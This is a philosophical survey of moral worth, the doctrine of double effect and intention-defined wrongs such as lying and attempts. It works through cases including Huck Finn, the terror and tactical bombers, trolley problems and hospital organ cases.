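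Singh thought that a person deserves credit for doing the right thing only if she acts for moral reasons strong enough to make the act right, and is moved by them because she takes them to be moral reasons of that strength. He gave the example of Anna, who tells a friend a painful truth because she cares about honesty, and doesn't care at all about hurting the friend. Honesty happens to matter more in this case, so Anna does the right thing. Singh thought that she deserves no credit for it, because she never weighed honesty against her friend's feelings and would have told the truth just as readily if it had been cruel to do so.

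In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, Arridge (2025) began from reports by morally outstanding people that they responded to difficult situations spontaneously, without deliberating. Arridge argued that an action has full moral worth only if it is spontaneous as well as responsive to reasons, so having to deliberate is a kind of defect. This need not conflict with Singh's view of Anna. A better friend might see at once both that the truth will hurt and that she has to tell it. Anna lacks any sensitivity to her friend's feelings, whether or not she stops to think about them.

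Cunningham thought that a person earns credit by acting because of the features that make an act right and by using practical knowledge of how to respond to such features. Lucy doesn't know how to respond to promises. A person can have this knowledge without believing that the act is right, just as a native speaker can use a language correctly and be wrong about its grammar. Huck would therefore be able to earn credit even though his opinions about slavery are terrible.

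Tal and Tierney approached the question through wrong acts. They took up Susan Wolf's suggestion that our intuitions about blame are more developed than those about praise, because undeserved blame is an injustice and undeserved praise is usually harmless. They argued that both kinds of motive affect how much blame people deserve for acting wrongly, and that we should expect the same for credit. For example, suppose one boy pulls a cat's tail to hurt it, and another because his mother has told him it is wrong and he wants to do something wrong. Most people will think worse of either boy than of one who pulls it out of curiosity. The step from blame to credit is less secure, because the two can have different requirements.

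### Arpaly's argument that we cannot accept both

In *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, a draft for volume 20 of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, Arpaly argued that accepting both motives is contradictory. The argument starts from Kant's idea that a good will keeps its value even when it achieves nothing, which Arpaly summed up as "at least you tried".

1. If a motive earns credit for right acts, nobody is blameworthy for a wrong act that they did purely from that motive.
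2. People sometimes do wrong purely because they want to do right, when they have an honest but false moral belief.
3. So if wanting to do right earns credit, an honest belief that one is acting rightly excuses one from blame.
4. If believing that an act is right excuses one from blame, believing that an act is wrong rules out credit.
5. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong.
6. So if wanting to do right earns credit, Huck deserves none.
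7. But if acting for the features that make an act right earns credit, Huck does deserve some.
8. So the two motives cannot both earn credit.

Arpaly calls a belief honest if it does not come from self-deception, wishful thinking or earlier wrongdoing. Some philosophers doubt that anyone holds false moral beliefs honestly. Arpaly suspected that they may be right about most Nazis, who had heard other views and had motives for rejecting them. But Kant thought that masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because everybody he knew thought so too.

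The fourth step rests on a comparison with ignorance of facts. If Eve gives Sasha poison, believing it is a vitamin pill, she is not to blame. If she gives him a vitamin pill that she believes is poison, because she likes watching him swallow purple pills, she deserves no credit for improving his health. Arpaly thought that if moral ignorance can excuse people from blame, it must also be able to deprive them of credit. Huck would then deserve no credit, because he believes he is doing wrong. Zimmerman has gone further and argued that Huck is blameworthy.

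One response is that wanting to do right earns only partial credit. Suppose a teacher cheers up a sad student by passing on a real compliment, but would have invented one if there had been none. The teacher deserves some credit for kindness, even though the same kindness might have led to a blameworthy lie. Perhaps wanting to do right is similar. Arpaly replied that a mixture of motives that earns full credit still cannot lead to blameworthy acts. But if the mixture includes a wish to do whatever one believes is right, it can lead a person with vile beliefs to do vile things. Either that person is blameworthy, and the mixture does not earn full credit, or their beliefs excuse them, and Huck loses credit because of his beliefs after all.

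Another response is that there are two kinds of credit, one for each motive. Arpaly objected by imagining two people who have always acted well. Diana wants to do whatever is right, while Deirdre cares about the things that in fact make acts right. A clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something terrible. Diana does it, but Deirdre refuses, even though she now believes that refusing is wrong. Arpaly thought that we must still ask which of them is behaving as a good person would.

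The weakest point in the argument is the comparison with Eve. Because she believes the pill is poison, she can't be giving it to Sasha for the sake of his health, so her mistake rules out the motive that would earn her credit. However wrong Huck is about what morality requires, he can still see that Jim is a person and act on that. So one can hold that an honest moral mistake excuses some people from blame without holding that it takes away Huck's credit.

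Someone who says this will have to excuse some people who do terrible things. Another boy from Huck's town might also like Jim but turn him in, with a heavy heart, because everyone he trusts has told him that it is his duty. He would have done something dreadful to Jim, and Huck is the one to admire. But it doesn't follow that the other boy deserves as much blame as a man who turns Jim in for the reward.

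## Whether a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong

The man who turns Jim in for the reward and the boy who does it with a heavy heart both do Jim a terrible wrong, and their different motives affect only how much blame they deserve. According to the permissibility claim, intentions can also affect whether an act is wrong. Two people might do the same thing to the same victims, with the same results, and one would act permissibly while the other acted wrongly, because their aims differed.

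According to McMahan, until about 1970 most moral philosophers accepted that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, in the form of the doctrine of double effect. McMahan still accepts it, but by 2009 he thought it had probably become a minority view. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read submissions by junior philosophers who dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

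### The doctrine and the two bombers

Aquinas used the idea behind the doctrine to explain how someone may kill an attacker in self-defence. The defender intends to save their own life, and the attacker's death is a second effect of the same act. Later Catholic theologians turned this into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if four things are true.

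1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers usually test the doctrine on two pilots, both fighting on the just side of a war. In McMahan's version, a military facility stands next to a children's hospital, and any raid on the facility will destroy both. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility because doing so will win the war, and he foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. He aims at the facility only because the explosion will destroy the hospital. The two pilots act in the same way, and either raid would kill the children and win the war.

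The first and fourth conditions give the same result for both bombers. Each bombs a military target, and if winning the war is important enough to justify the children's deaths in one case, it is in the other too. But the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the hospital were empty, so he meets the second and third conditions. The terror bomber fails both, because he needs the children to die. A pilot who bombed the same target out of hatred for the children, without expecting their deaths to help win the war, would fail only the second.

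The third condition makes most sense if it is about the agent's plan rather than what actually happens, and in that case it mostly repeats the second. Suppose the tactical bomber destroys the facility, but the enemy government surrenders in horror at the children's deaths before its weapons run short. The deaths have brought about the victory, though the pilot did not plan it that way. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the doctrine's most influential critic, thought that this turn of events could hardly make his raid wrong, and McMahan agrees.

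The doctrine of double effect permits some intended harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends to remove the leg, and a dentist may have to cause pain to find out where it hurts. The doctrine also rules out some harm that nobody intends. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and justify it by saying he intended only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must also try to reduce it, even at some risk to themselves. The rules of war likewise require attackers to take precautions and, unless circumstances do not permit it, to give warning. Philosophers who discuss the example of the tactical bomber rarely say whether he has warned the hospital.

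In traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine of double effect, no good result can justify killing an innocent person as a means. Secular defenders usually make the weaker claim that it takes a greater good to justify harming someone as a means than to justify the same harm as a side effect.

### Drugs and organs

In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described three hospital cases that seem to support the doctrine.

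- In Drug Shortage, five patients in Room B and one in Room A have the same disease and will soon die without treatment. The man in Room A is so ill that curing him would use up all the medicine. Everyone agrees that the doctors may give it to the five.
- In Transplant, the five need organs, and the man in Room A has come in for a check-up. The doctors could give him a lethal injection and share out his organs. Everyone agrees that they may not.
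- In Drug/Transplant, the five need organs and the man in Room A has the disease. The doctors have the medicine that would cure him. If they withhold it, he will die soon enough for his organs to save the five. Everyone Scanlon asked thought that this was wrong too.

The claim that killing is worse than letting die might explain the first two cases, but it does not explain why Drug/Transplant differs from Drug Shortage, because the doctors withhold a drug from the man in both. The doctrine of double effect offers another explanation. In Drug Shortage the man's death is of no use to anyone, and the doctors would be delighted if he recovered by himself, whereas in Drug/Transplant his recovery would ruin their plan.

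Hospitals have special duties to their patients, which might be affecting people's judgement, so Scanlon used a case set on a road instead. A driver hears on the radio that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has stalled nearby. The driver may leave it there to reach another stalled car carrying medicine to five people. But it seems wrong to leave it there so that the man will die and five other people can have his organs.

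### Why it might be worse to use people

Scanlon thought that nobody had satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing a harm should matter morally. Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) had offered an explanation based loosely on Kant. Someone who harms people as a means also insults them by presuming that they are available for his purposes. The terror bomber treats the children as material in this way, while the tactical bomber has no use for them. On Quinn's account, people's right not to be harmed is harder to override when somebody is using them like this, so a good that justifies the tactical bomber's raid may be too small to justify the terror bomber's.

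Saying that the terror bomber uses people is not enough to defend the doctrine of double effect. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objected that this only redescribes what the doctrine condemns, and implies that benefiting people as a means is wrong. A landlord who mends a tenant's boiler because he hopes she will recommend the building to her friends is using her, but she has nothing to complain about. Quinn's account avoids this problem because it applies only where the person being used also has a right against the harm.

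That restriction causes a different problem. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) imagined a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. Lightning has a one-in-a-million chance of striking the uncle, and it does. If the nephew only wanted the windows closed, he did nothing wrong. If he wanted to inherit, and thought that anything so safe was worth a try, McMahan thought this entirely changed the morality of the act. But the request violates none of the uncle's rights, so on Quinn's account there is no right for the bad intention to strengthen. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless therefore argued, in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, that people have an independent right against being used harmfully, whether or not the act would violate some other right.

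The uncle's case supports the doctrine less than McMahan suggests. The nephew is clearly a horrible person, but a critic can say that we are reacting only to his character, and that it isn't wrong to ask a relative to take a one-in-a-million risk.

### How close a harm must be to count as intended

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they hid in deep shelters and came out after the surrender, his plan would still work. He can therefore say that he didn't intend their deaths, and if he is right, the doctrine does not condemn him.

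Philippa Foot had already shown how ridiculous this kind of excuse can be. A fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while the water rises behind him. His companions could blast their way out with a stick of dynamite and say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

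Defenders of the doctrine of double effect could say that people intend anything very close to what they are aiming at, and that blowing a man up is very close to killing him. But McMahan noted that this would also condemn some acts the doctrine was supposed to allow. If someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range, followers of Aquinas say that she may intend only to stop him. But burning him is about as close to killing him as bombing civilians is to killing them.

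Quinn tried to avoid the question by changing the doctrine. His version covers cases where an agent deliberately involves someone in something to further his purpose by way of that involvement, and the person is harmed as a result. He called this direct agency. The terror bomber's act qualifies because he certainly intends the bombs to explode on the civilians, whether or not he intends them to die.

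Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, replied with cases that Quinn's version of the doctrine classifies badly. Jack wants to be alone in the library with Mary, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse by telling him that there will be music. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing on the way and that one of them will kill Sam. He gains nothing from Sam's death and would be just as happy if Sam arrived safely, so he resembles the tactical bomber. But Quinn has to class this as direct agency, because Sam dies on a journey that Jack sent him on for Jack's own purposes. In another pair of cases, a bomb has turned up next to some valuable books. We either send Mary to carry it away without telling her what it is, or carry it to the far end of the library ourselves, put it on the table where she is reading, and run. Quinn has to say, implausibly, that the second is easier to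 justify, because we aren't using Mary for anything.

A distinction can be useful without having a sharp edge, like the one between bald men and hairy ones. Most people have no doubt which side of the line the cavers with the dynamite are on. But the doctrine is supposed to explain which harms are harder to justify. If its defenders decide what is close enough by first asking which acts seem wrong, the doctrine does not explain why those acts are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no clear solution to this problem has emerged.

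### The loop

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think that she may turn it but may not stop it by pushing a large man in front of it, although that would also kill one and save five. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference, because the person on the side track dies as a side effect, while the large man's body stops the trolley.

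In Thomson's later Loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line beyond the five, so a diverted trolley would come back and kill them if it didn't hit the one man first. The bystander can therefore save the five only if the trolley hits him. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track can't make a major moral difference. If she is right, it is sometimes permissible to kill someone as a means where the doctrine forbids it.

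Frances Kamm, another critic of the doctrine, questioned whether someone who acts only because the act will have a certain result must intend that result. If not, the bystander in Loop need not intend to hit the man. McMahan thought that Michael Otsuka had answered her decisively, and he added his own reply by extending the story. After turning the trolley, the bystander finds that she has time to free the man on the side track. In the original case she obviously must. In Loop, freeing him would mean losing the five, so to save them she would have to leave him there on purpose. McMahan saw no important difference between leaving him there and pushing the large man, and concluded that she shouldn't have turned the trolley.

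This is persuasive, but someone who is sure that she may turn the trolley in the loop can accept that she may also leave the man where he is. The case mostly shows that people's intuitions conflict. In a sense, Thomson stopped relying on it in 2008, when she decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley even on the original track. She argued that since the bystander wouldn't be willing to kill herself to save the five, she isn't entitled to kill somebody else. If that is right, Loop is not an example of permissible killing and can't count against the doctrine.

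### Telling the pilot to look inward

In Thomson's best-known argument, a pilot asks whether he may drop his bombs, and an adviser says that it all depends on what he would be intending if he did. Thomson called this a "queer performance". Scanlon retold the story with an air force commander who brings a plan for a raid to the prime minister.

1. If a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong, then whether someone may do a thing sometimes depends on what they would intend in doing it.
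2. If so, a person who wants to know whether they may do it will sometimes have to examine their own intentions.
3. It is absurd to tell a pilot to examine his own intentions in order to find out whether he may drop his bombs.
4. So a bad intention cannot make a permissible act wrong.

McMahan rejected the second step. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has decided whether the raid is permissible, so he would find none if he looked for one. The terror bomber, by contrast, already has his reason and may want to know whether he is allowed to drop the bombs *for that reason*. Thomson and the doctrine's defenders can agree that frightening a government does not justify killing children, so McMahan thinks the answer is no.

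Thomson could reply that the terror bomber has asked two questions. One is whether he may drop the bombs, and the answer is the same for him as for any other pilot. The other is whether terrorising people is a good reason to drop them, and it isn't. McMahan has shown that it makes sense to ask about intentions in advance, but he needs to show that the second question is about permissibility and not just about the pilot. Ordinary speech doesn't settle this. People might well say "You may visit your aunt, but not to get your hands on her money", but that could be either a prohibition or a warning about becoming greedy.

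Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, rejected the third step, at least for people facing temptation. Dieters who resolve to put any leftovers straight into the freezer lose more weight than dieters who only aim to lose weight. The advantage disappears if they add a reason, such as "because I want to remain slim", since thinking about the reason gives them a chance to argue with it. Holton thought that moral resolutions work in the same way. An interrogator who is angry about a bombing and looks only at the facts of the case will find it easy to persuade himself that this prisoner is an exception. He is less likely to do so if he has resolved never to torture anyone. To keep that resolution, he has to know whether he is torturing someone, which means looking at his own intentions.

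This is good advice for interrogators, and Ross had already recommended examining one's motives to guard against self-deception. But a protection against bad judgement is not part of what makes the judgement right. Holton saw this, and pointed out that we find nothing missing in a person who behaves well without consulting any resolutions. He also did not want to revive the doctrine in its literal form. He thought that moral judgement starts from intentional actions such as theft and torture, and that changing the intention usually changes the act. The two bombers would then be doing different things, rather than the same thing with different intentions.

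### The malicious doctor and the murderous husband

Thomson attributed the doctrine's appeal to a failure to see that whether someone may do a thing is "just not the same as" whether doing it shows them to be a bad person. Suppose a dying patient asks for the only drug that will relieve his great pain, though it will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, glad that he will die. Scanlon, discussing the case, thought it would be strange to say that her bad motive means she may not give him the drug, or that he has to wait for a doctor with a better one.

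This is convincing about the doctor, but the case may not be a fair test. S. Matthew Liao argued in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon rely on contain confounding factors, and that intention can affect permissibility once these are removed. One likely confounder here is that the patient wants the drug. If an earlier death is good for him, the drug does not harm him, and the doctrine of double effect is only about harms. The case is also medically unrealistic. Palliative care specialists have repeatedly said that opioids, used properly, rarely hasten death, although philosophers and some doctors have long assumed that they do.

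Another of Thomson's examples is Alfred, whose wife is dying. He buys what he thinks is poison to hasten her death, but it is really the only cure for her disease. Thomson thought he may surely give it to her. McMahan replied that Alfred's false belief complicates the case. If a loving husband had the same cure and was equally convinced that it was poison, we would be just as unsure what to say about him, even though he has no bad intention. The difficulty comes from the difference between what is permissible given the facts and what is permissible given a person's beliefs.

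Suppose the medicine is so rare and expensive that Alfred has no duty to give it to his wife. McMahan thought it would be wrong for Alfred to give it to her believing that he was murdering her, but that we should still encourage him to do it. Thomson had said that anyone who thinks it wrong for Alfred to give her the medicine should be ashamed of even wanting him to. McMahan answered that each of us is mainly responsible for our own intentions. He thought that a commander who has to choose between a well-meaning pilot who will probably miss and an expert who would be bombing to cause terror may send the expert. He also thought that, if we could prevent either 100 murders or 101 accidental deaths, we should prevent the accidental deaths.

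This makes the doctrine much less strange in practice, but it also makes the charge of wrongdoing less significant. The expert pilot's raid is supposedly wrong, yet his commander may order it and should be glad when it succeeds. McMahan gives some reasons for regret. The pilot stains his moral record, and it may be worse for the victims to be killed intentionally. But he admits that these reasons are weak, and that even one broken leg could outweigh them. It is then hard to see much difference between saying that the pilot acts wrongly and saying that he acts permissibly but badly.

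### Guiding an action and appraising an agent

Scanlon thought that Thomson had the right idea but that her explanation needed more detail. We can use moral principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to appraise how somebody decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. Others can criticise me for thinking that the money was a good enough reason. But if I had asked beforehand why I shouldn't break the promise, the answer would have been that I promised, not that I would be aiming at my own profit.

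He explained terror bombing in the same way. In war, deadly force is permissible only if it serves a military objective, the attackers take enough care to spare civilians, and the deaths are in proportion to the objective. Killing civilians to weaken public support for the war is not a military objective, so a raid that does only that is wrong, whoever carries it out and for whatever reason. The pilot also reasons badly, because he thinks the public's fear justifies the raid, and people mistake this error for what makes the raid wrong. Likewise, in Drug/Transplant, doctors must treat the man in Room A if they can, and other people's need for his organs doesn't justify an exception, because his body is not a resource that belongs to everyone.

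On this account, the wrongness of ordinary terror bombing does not depend on the bomber's intention. A raid that hits a munitions plant and also frightens the public is permissible exactly when a raid that only hit the plant would be. So in McMahan's example, where the terror bomber's only possible target is a military facility, Scanlon's principle permits the raid. The bomber's aim is a reason to criticise the bomber, but it does not make the raid wrong.

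The critics focused on the idea of a military objective. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, thought it ad hoc to say that shortening a war by destroying public morale brings no military advantage. Military law has to keep forbidding attacks on civilians, presumably because commanders find them advantageous. If Scanlon means that terror is not a *permissible* way to gain an advantage, he is assuming what he set out to explain. McMahan reported a related objection by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Suppose a pilot kills civilians so that enemy soldiers will lose heart and desert. Desertion is a military advantage, so Scanlon's principle seems to allow this kind of terrorism.

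McMahan added a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums and will surrender automatically if support for the war falls too low, so this pilot bombs a district full of the war's supporters until too few are left. The war ends without his creating any terror, so Scanlon cannot object that the victory comes about through something bad like fear, as he might with the terror bomber. Scanlon could object that the deaths are the cause of the victory and not a by-product of it. McMahan found it hard to believe that this causal difference matters by itself, apart from anyone's plan.

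Scanlon had anticipated something like this. He considered a rule that, apart from self-defence, the advantages other people get from someone's death can never justify an exception to the ban on killing. That would forbid all three raids, but it would also forbid turning the trolley in Loop, which he thought was permissible, and he said that the right rule might have to be weaker and more complicated. Someone who disagrees with him about Loop can adopt the rule, which would have most of the same implications as the doctrine without mentioning intentions.

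Lippert-Rasmussen also challenged the idea that supporters of the doctrine confuse bad reasoning with wrong action. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes his two examples. The Altruistic Terror Bomber stands to make some money from her raid but ignores this, and kills civilians only to end the war and limit the total number of deaths. The Selfish Tactical Bomber cares about neither civilians nor ending the war, and destroys an ammunition factory only to make the same amount of money. If supporters were confused in this way, they should condemn the selfish pilot's raid more strongly, because his reasoning is worse. They condemn the altruist's raid instead, so they must be reacting to something other than how well the pilots reason.

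Wołk disagrees, arguing that the selfish pilot reasons better because he at least chooses a permissible raid. But a pilot who doesn't care about civilians chooses a permissible raid by luck, like Kant's shopkeeper. The examples seem to show that supporters of the doctrine aren't making the mistake Scanlon attributes to them. They don't show that the doctrine is true, since Scanlon's principle also condemns the altruist's raid and allows the selfish pilot's.

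### Whether people can choose their reasons

In his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon added an argument that recalls Ross's reason for keeping motives out of duty. A woman sees that a man she hates is in danger of dying. She would be happy to see him die, but not yet, because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on campaigning. So she saves him. Scanlon argued that saving him must be permissible. She can't choose to do it for a better reason, because people can't choose what to see as a reason, and he thought that questions of permissibility arise only about things we can choose between.

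McMahan pointed out that the permissibility claim doesn't condemn this rescue, because it forbids only acting with *wrongful* intentions, and trying to keep money out of an opponent's campaign isn't wrongful. Similarly, people who refrain from stealing only because they fear prison have an acceptable reason, though not an admirable one.

He also argued that Scanlon's principle has an absurd implication. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger. He would get no thanks or reputation from it, so the only reason he has to save her is that she will otherwise die, and he is indifferent to that. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, it seems he can't choose to save her. By Scanlon's principle, it would then not be wrong for him to let her die. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, made a similar point about means. We choose means by judging which of them we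 have good reason to take, so if those judgements aren't choices, we don't choose our means either, and nothing done as a means to an end could be wrong.

Cavanaugh objected that Scanlon lets the moral standard depend on people who are bad at morality. He compared the rescuer with a woman he called Robynne Hood, who can act out of concern for the poor only by stealing. Forbidding her to steal stops her from acting for a good reason, but nobody thinks this is a problem for the rule against stealing. Even some people who agree with Scanlon's conclusion reject this argument for it. Markoč (2016) argued in *It's Not the Thought that Counts* that intentions do not in themselves affect whether an act is permissible, but thought that people can choose to act for a reason.

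### What the victims can complain about

Kamm assumed that the tactical bomber's raid is permissible and asked whether the people in the hospital have a right that the terror bomber not drop the same bombs unless he does so for a good reason. She thought they don't, because the raid kills them either way and nothing that affects them would be different if the pilot had better intentions. If they have no such right, he acts permissibly.

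McMahan tried to show that this argument would undermine Kamm's belief that killing is often worse than letting die. His example, the Altruistic Killer, has several stages.

An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You can save him only by firing a gun whose recoil will break several of your bones. That is more than morality can demand, so you may let him die. Now suppose you are very generous and would normally accept the broken bones, but you realise that his organs could save several other people, so you let him die for their sake. Someone who thinks intentions make no difference has to say this is still permissible. Finally, suppose you realise that the murderer might damage the organs, so you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself, breaking your bones.

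Almost everyone will think the last step is wrong. But the man would have died at the same time anyway, so it is hard for him to point to anything affecting him that makes shooting him worse than letting his enemy do it. If the lack of such a complaint makes the terror bomber's raid permissible, it should make the shooting permissible too. Kamm thinks people's right not to be killed is stronger than their right to be saved, even when the outcome for them is the same. McMahan suggested that they could likewise have an especially strong right not to be killed as a means, as Quinn had proposed.

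A well-known case from Bernard Williams points the other way. A traveller comes across a soldier about to execute twenty villagers, and the soldier offers to release nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Most people think the traveller may do it, because the villager would have died anyway. McMahan replied that in his own example you could save the man but use him instead, although he left open how much it matters that a victim would have died anyway.

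Kamm can also say that the victims in the two cases are in different positions. The man with the valuable organs can complain about something you did to him, which was to shoot him. The children in the hospital can complain that the pilot bombed them, but they would have had the same complaint against the tactical bomber. All they can add is a complaint about the terror bomber's intention. McMahan's example shows that a person can have a complaint about an act that makes them no worse off, but not that they can have a complaint about an intention, so he still needs Quinn's idea that being used is a wrong in itself. Many people find that idea natural when they imagine being used themselves.

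### What remains in dispute

Even if all these arguments against double effect succeeded, intentions might affect permissibility in some other way. Ulrike Heuer makes this point in *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*, noting that critics of the doctrine tend to conclude straight from its falsity that intentions are irrelevant. Scanlon was more cautious. He thought that if you tell a friend your plans for running for office while she secretly intends to run for the same post, it is wrong for her to let you go on. But he explained the wrong by your false belief about what is going on between you, so her intention matters only because of a more basic duty not to take advantage of people's mistakes. McMahan agrees that there are such special cases. The disagreement is about whether an intention to harm can make an act wrong by itself.

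In a recent article, Wołk accepts Scanlon's criticism, but only against an absolutist version of the doctrine, on which it is always wrong to aim at an innocent person's death. Wołk notes that none of the critics discussed in the article defends that version, and Lillehammer also observed that Scanlon's definition is not the standard one. But most of the arguments against the doctrine don't depend on its being absolute. If it is absurd to tell a pilot that everything depends on his intention, it is also odd to tell him that his intention raises the number of lives he would have to save. Moderate versions are easier to believe because they allow exceptions, but their defenders still need to answer Thomson and Kamm.

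According to Wołk, Melissa Moschella argues in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine looks arbitrary only because critics have taken it out of the wider theory, derived from Aquinas, to which it belongs. Wołk replies that medical codes and the American military's law of war manual use similar reasoning without that theory, and that doctors and officers don't need to know Aquinas to follow it. This shows that the doctrine is useful outside its original setting, but a rule can be useful without being justified, and Moschella's claim is about its justification.

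The weakest premise in the attack seems to be that nobody can choose their reasons. Still in dispute are whether "May I do this?" is a separate question from "May I do this for this reason?" and whether a victim can have a claim about why somebody harms them. Neither side has an argument that settles these questions, so each has tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Markoč thinks the best evidence against the claim that intentions can affect permissibility is that every attempt to justify it has failed. McMahan thinks the claim explains too many of our firmest beliefs to be given up without a decisive objection, though he concedes that it might not occur to him to include it if he were designing morality from scratch.

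McMahan also thinks that critics who deny that intention affects permissibility have no equally good alternative. Bennett accepted that terror bombing may be permissible if the bomber thinks hard about the harm and looks for less lethal alternatives. Other critics have condemned tactical bombing too, which in practice leads to pacifism. Lionel McPherson suggested that terrorism is distinctively wrong because groups like al-Qaeda act without authority from the people they claim to represent. McMahan answered that elected governments authorised the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War, and that this made it no better.

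Scanlon's alternative is the most promising of these, and in real wars it would seldom lead to a different verdict from the doctrine of double effect. Suppose a commander can win by destroying either of two equally important factories, and chooses the one beside a children's hospital because he wants to spread terror. Supporters of the doctrine will say he acts wrongly because he intends the children's deaths, while Scanlon can say it is because he could have won without killing them.

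## Wrongs that are defined by an intention

The tactical bomber and the terror bomber drop the same bombs on the same target, so philosophers can ask whether their aims make a difference. Some wrongs don't allow this comparison, because without the intention the act would not be that kind of act. Someone who misremembers a date is not lying, and someone who walks into a bank to get out of the rain is not attempting a robbery. Murder, unlike manslaughter, requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and betrayal, direct discrimination and genocide also seem to depend on what the agent has in mind.

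Lillehammer uses an example of this kind against Scanlon. Someone tells your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and that the judges threw you out in the first round. The story is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but the speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that the intention is part of what the act is, rather than an extra feature that makes a neutral remark worse. The act is a deliberate humiliation, and anyone who sees that already knows what is wrong with it.

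This argument conflates two claims. The first is that a word such as "murder" or "lie" applies only if the agent has a certain intention. The second is that the intention makes the act wrong. A plunge into a swimming pool is a dive only if the swimmer means to do it, but diving into the shallow end is dangerous because the water is shallow, and it is just as dangerous to slip in. Similarly, the pharmacist who wants her patient dead is a murderer because of her aim, but the main objection to what she does may be that it kills him.

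One way to test the claim that an intention makes an act wrong is to take away the intention, keep everything else the same, and see whether the act is still wrong. If it is, something else is enough to make it wrong, though the intention might still make it worse.

### Lies that deceive nobody

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there. On this definition the prisoner has lied, although what he said was true.

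If every lie aims to deceive, then the wrongness of deceiving people explains why lying is wrong, when it is. Bald-faced lies are a problem for this explanation. *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests* (Stokke, 2016) discusses Thomas Carson's example of a student whom a dean accuses of cheating. The student knows that the dean knows she cheated, but she denies it because the dean never punishes anyone who does. She seems to be lying without hoping to deceive anyone.

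Jennifer Lackey objected that people who separate lying from deception can no longer give the obvious explanation of why lying is wrong. She kept lying tied to deception by counting any attempt to conceal information as deceptive. Fallis (2015) replied that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible account, and it is hard to say what the student conceals from a dean who already knows. Perhaps the student means to deceive the university and not the dean, but *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024) argues that people who tell such lies are trying to manipulate the institution without deceiving it.

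Roy Sorensen accepted that bald-faced lies are morally neutral, however annoying they are. Stokke thinks this is too lenient towards the student. In his view, lies are wrong for different reasons in different cases. Often they are wrong because they deceive, but the student's lie may be wrong because it obstructs justice. His view also explains why some bald-faced lies seem harmless, such as one that Krstić (2021) imagines. A murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio is too frightened to give the murderer away openly, so he lies, knowing that the police will see his nose grow.

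People can also deceive without lying. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him last night. John has no more reason to forgive her than if she had said no. So an intention to deceive can make a true statement wrong, and the student's lie can be wrong without that intention. All these liars believe that what they are saying is false.

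### Attempts that fail

A man buys rat poison to kill his wife, and the police arrest him outside the shop. He has not harmed her, and buying rat poison is not normally wrong, so it seems that only his intention could make the purchase wrong.

Markoč disagrees. He compares this man with another who buys the poison to kill rats but foresees that he will very probably use some of it on his wife. Markoč thinks that buying the poison is wrong in both cases, although the second man doesn't buy it to kill her. He also doubts that attempts always involve an intention to succeed. Someone who buys a lottery ticket at odds of a million to one tries to win, but can only hope to win, not intend to. This example works only if intending to win requires more than aiming to win.

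The risk to the wife would explain why both men act wrongly in buying the poison, since it is the same in both cases, but some attempts add no risk. A gunman shoots at his enemy's chest, not knowing that his enemy is wearing a bulletproof vest. Another husband buys poison when he already has a different one at home that he would certainly have used instead, so the purchase doesn't increase the danger.

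The case of the vest may be less of a problem than it looks, because Zimmerman's view that duty depends on the evidence can be applied to risk. The gunman's shot is extremely dangerous given what he has reason to believe. The same reasoning gives a sensible result for a man who sticks pins in a voodoo doll, since he has no good reason to expect this to hurt anyone. Markoč notes that some people are reluctant to call the pin-sticking attempted murder. But this approach doesn't help with the husband who already has poison at home.

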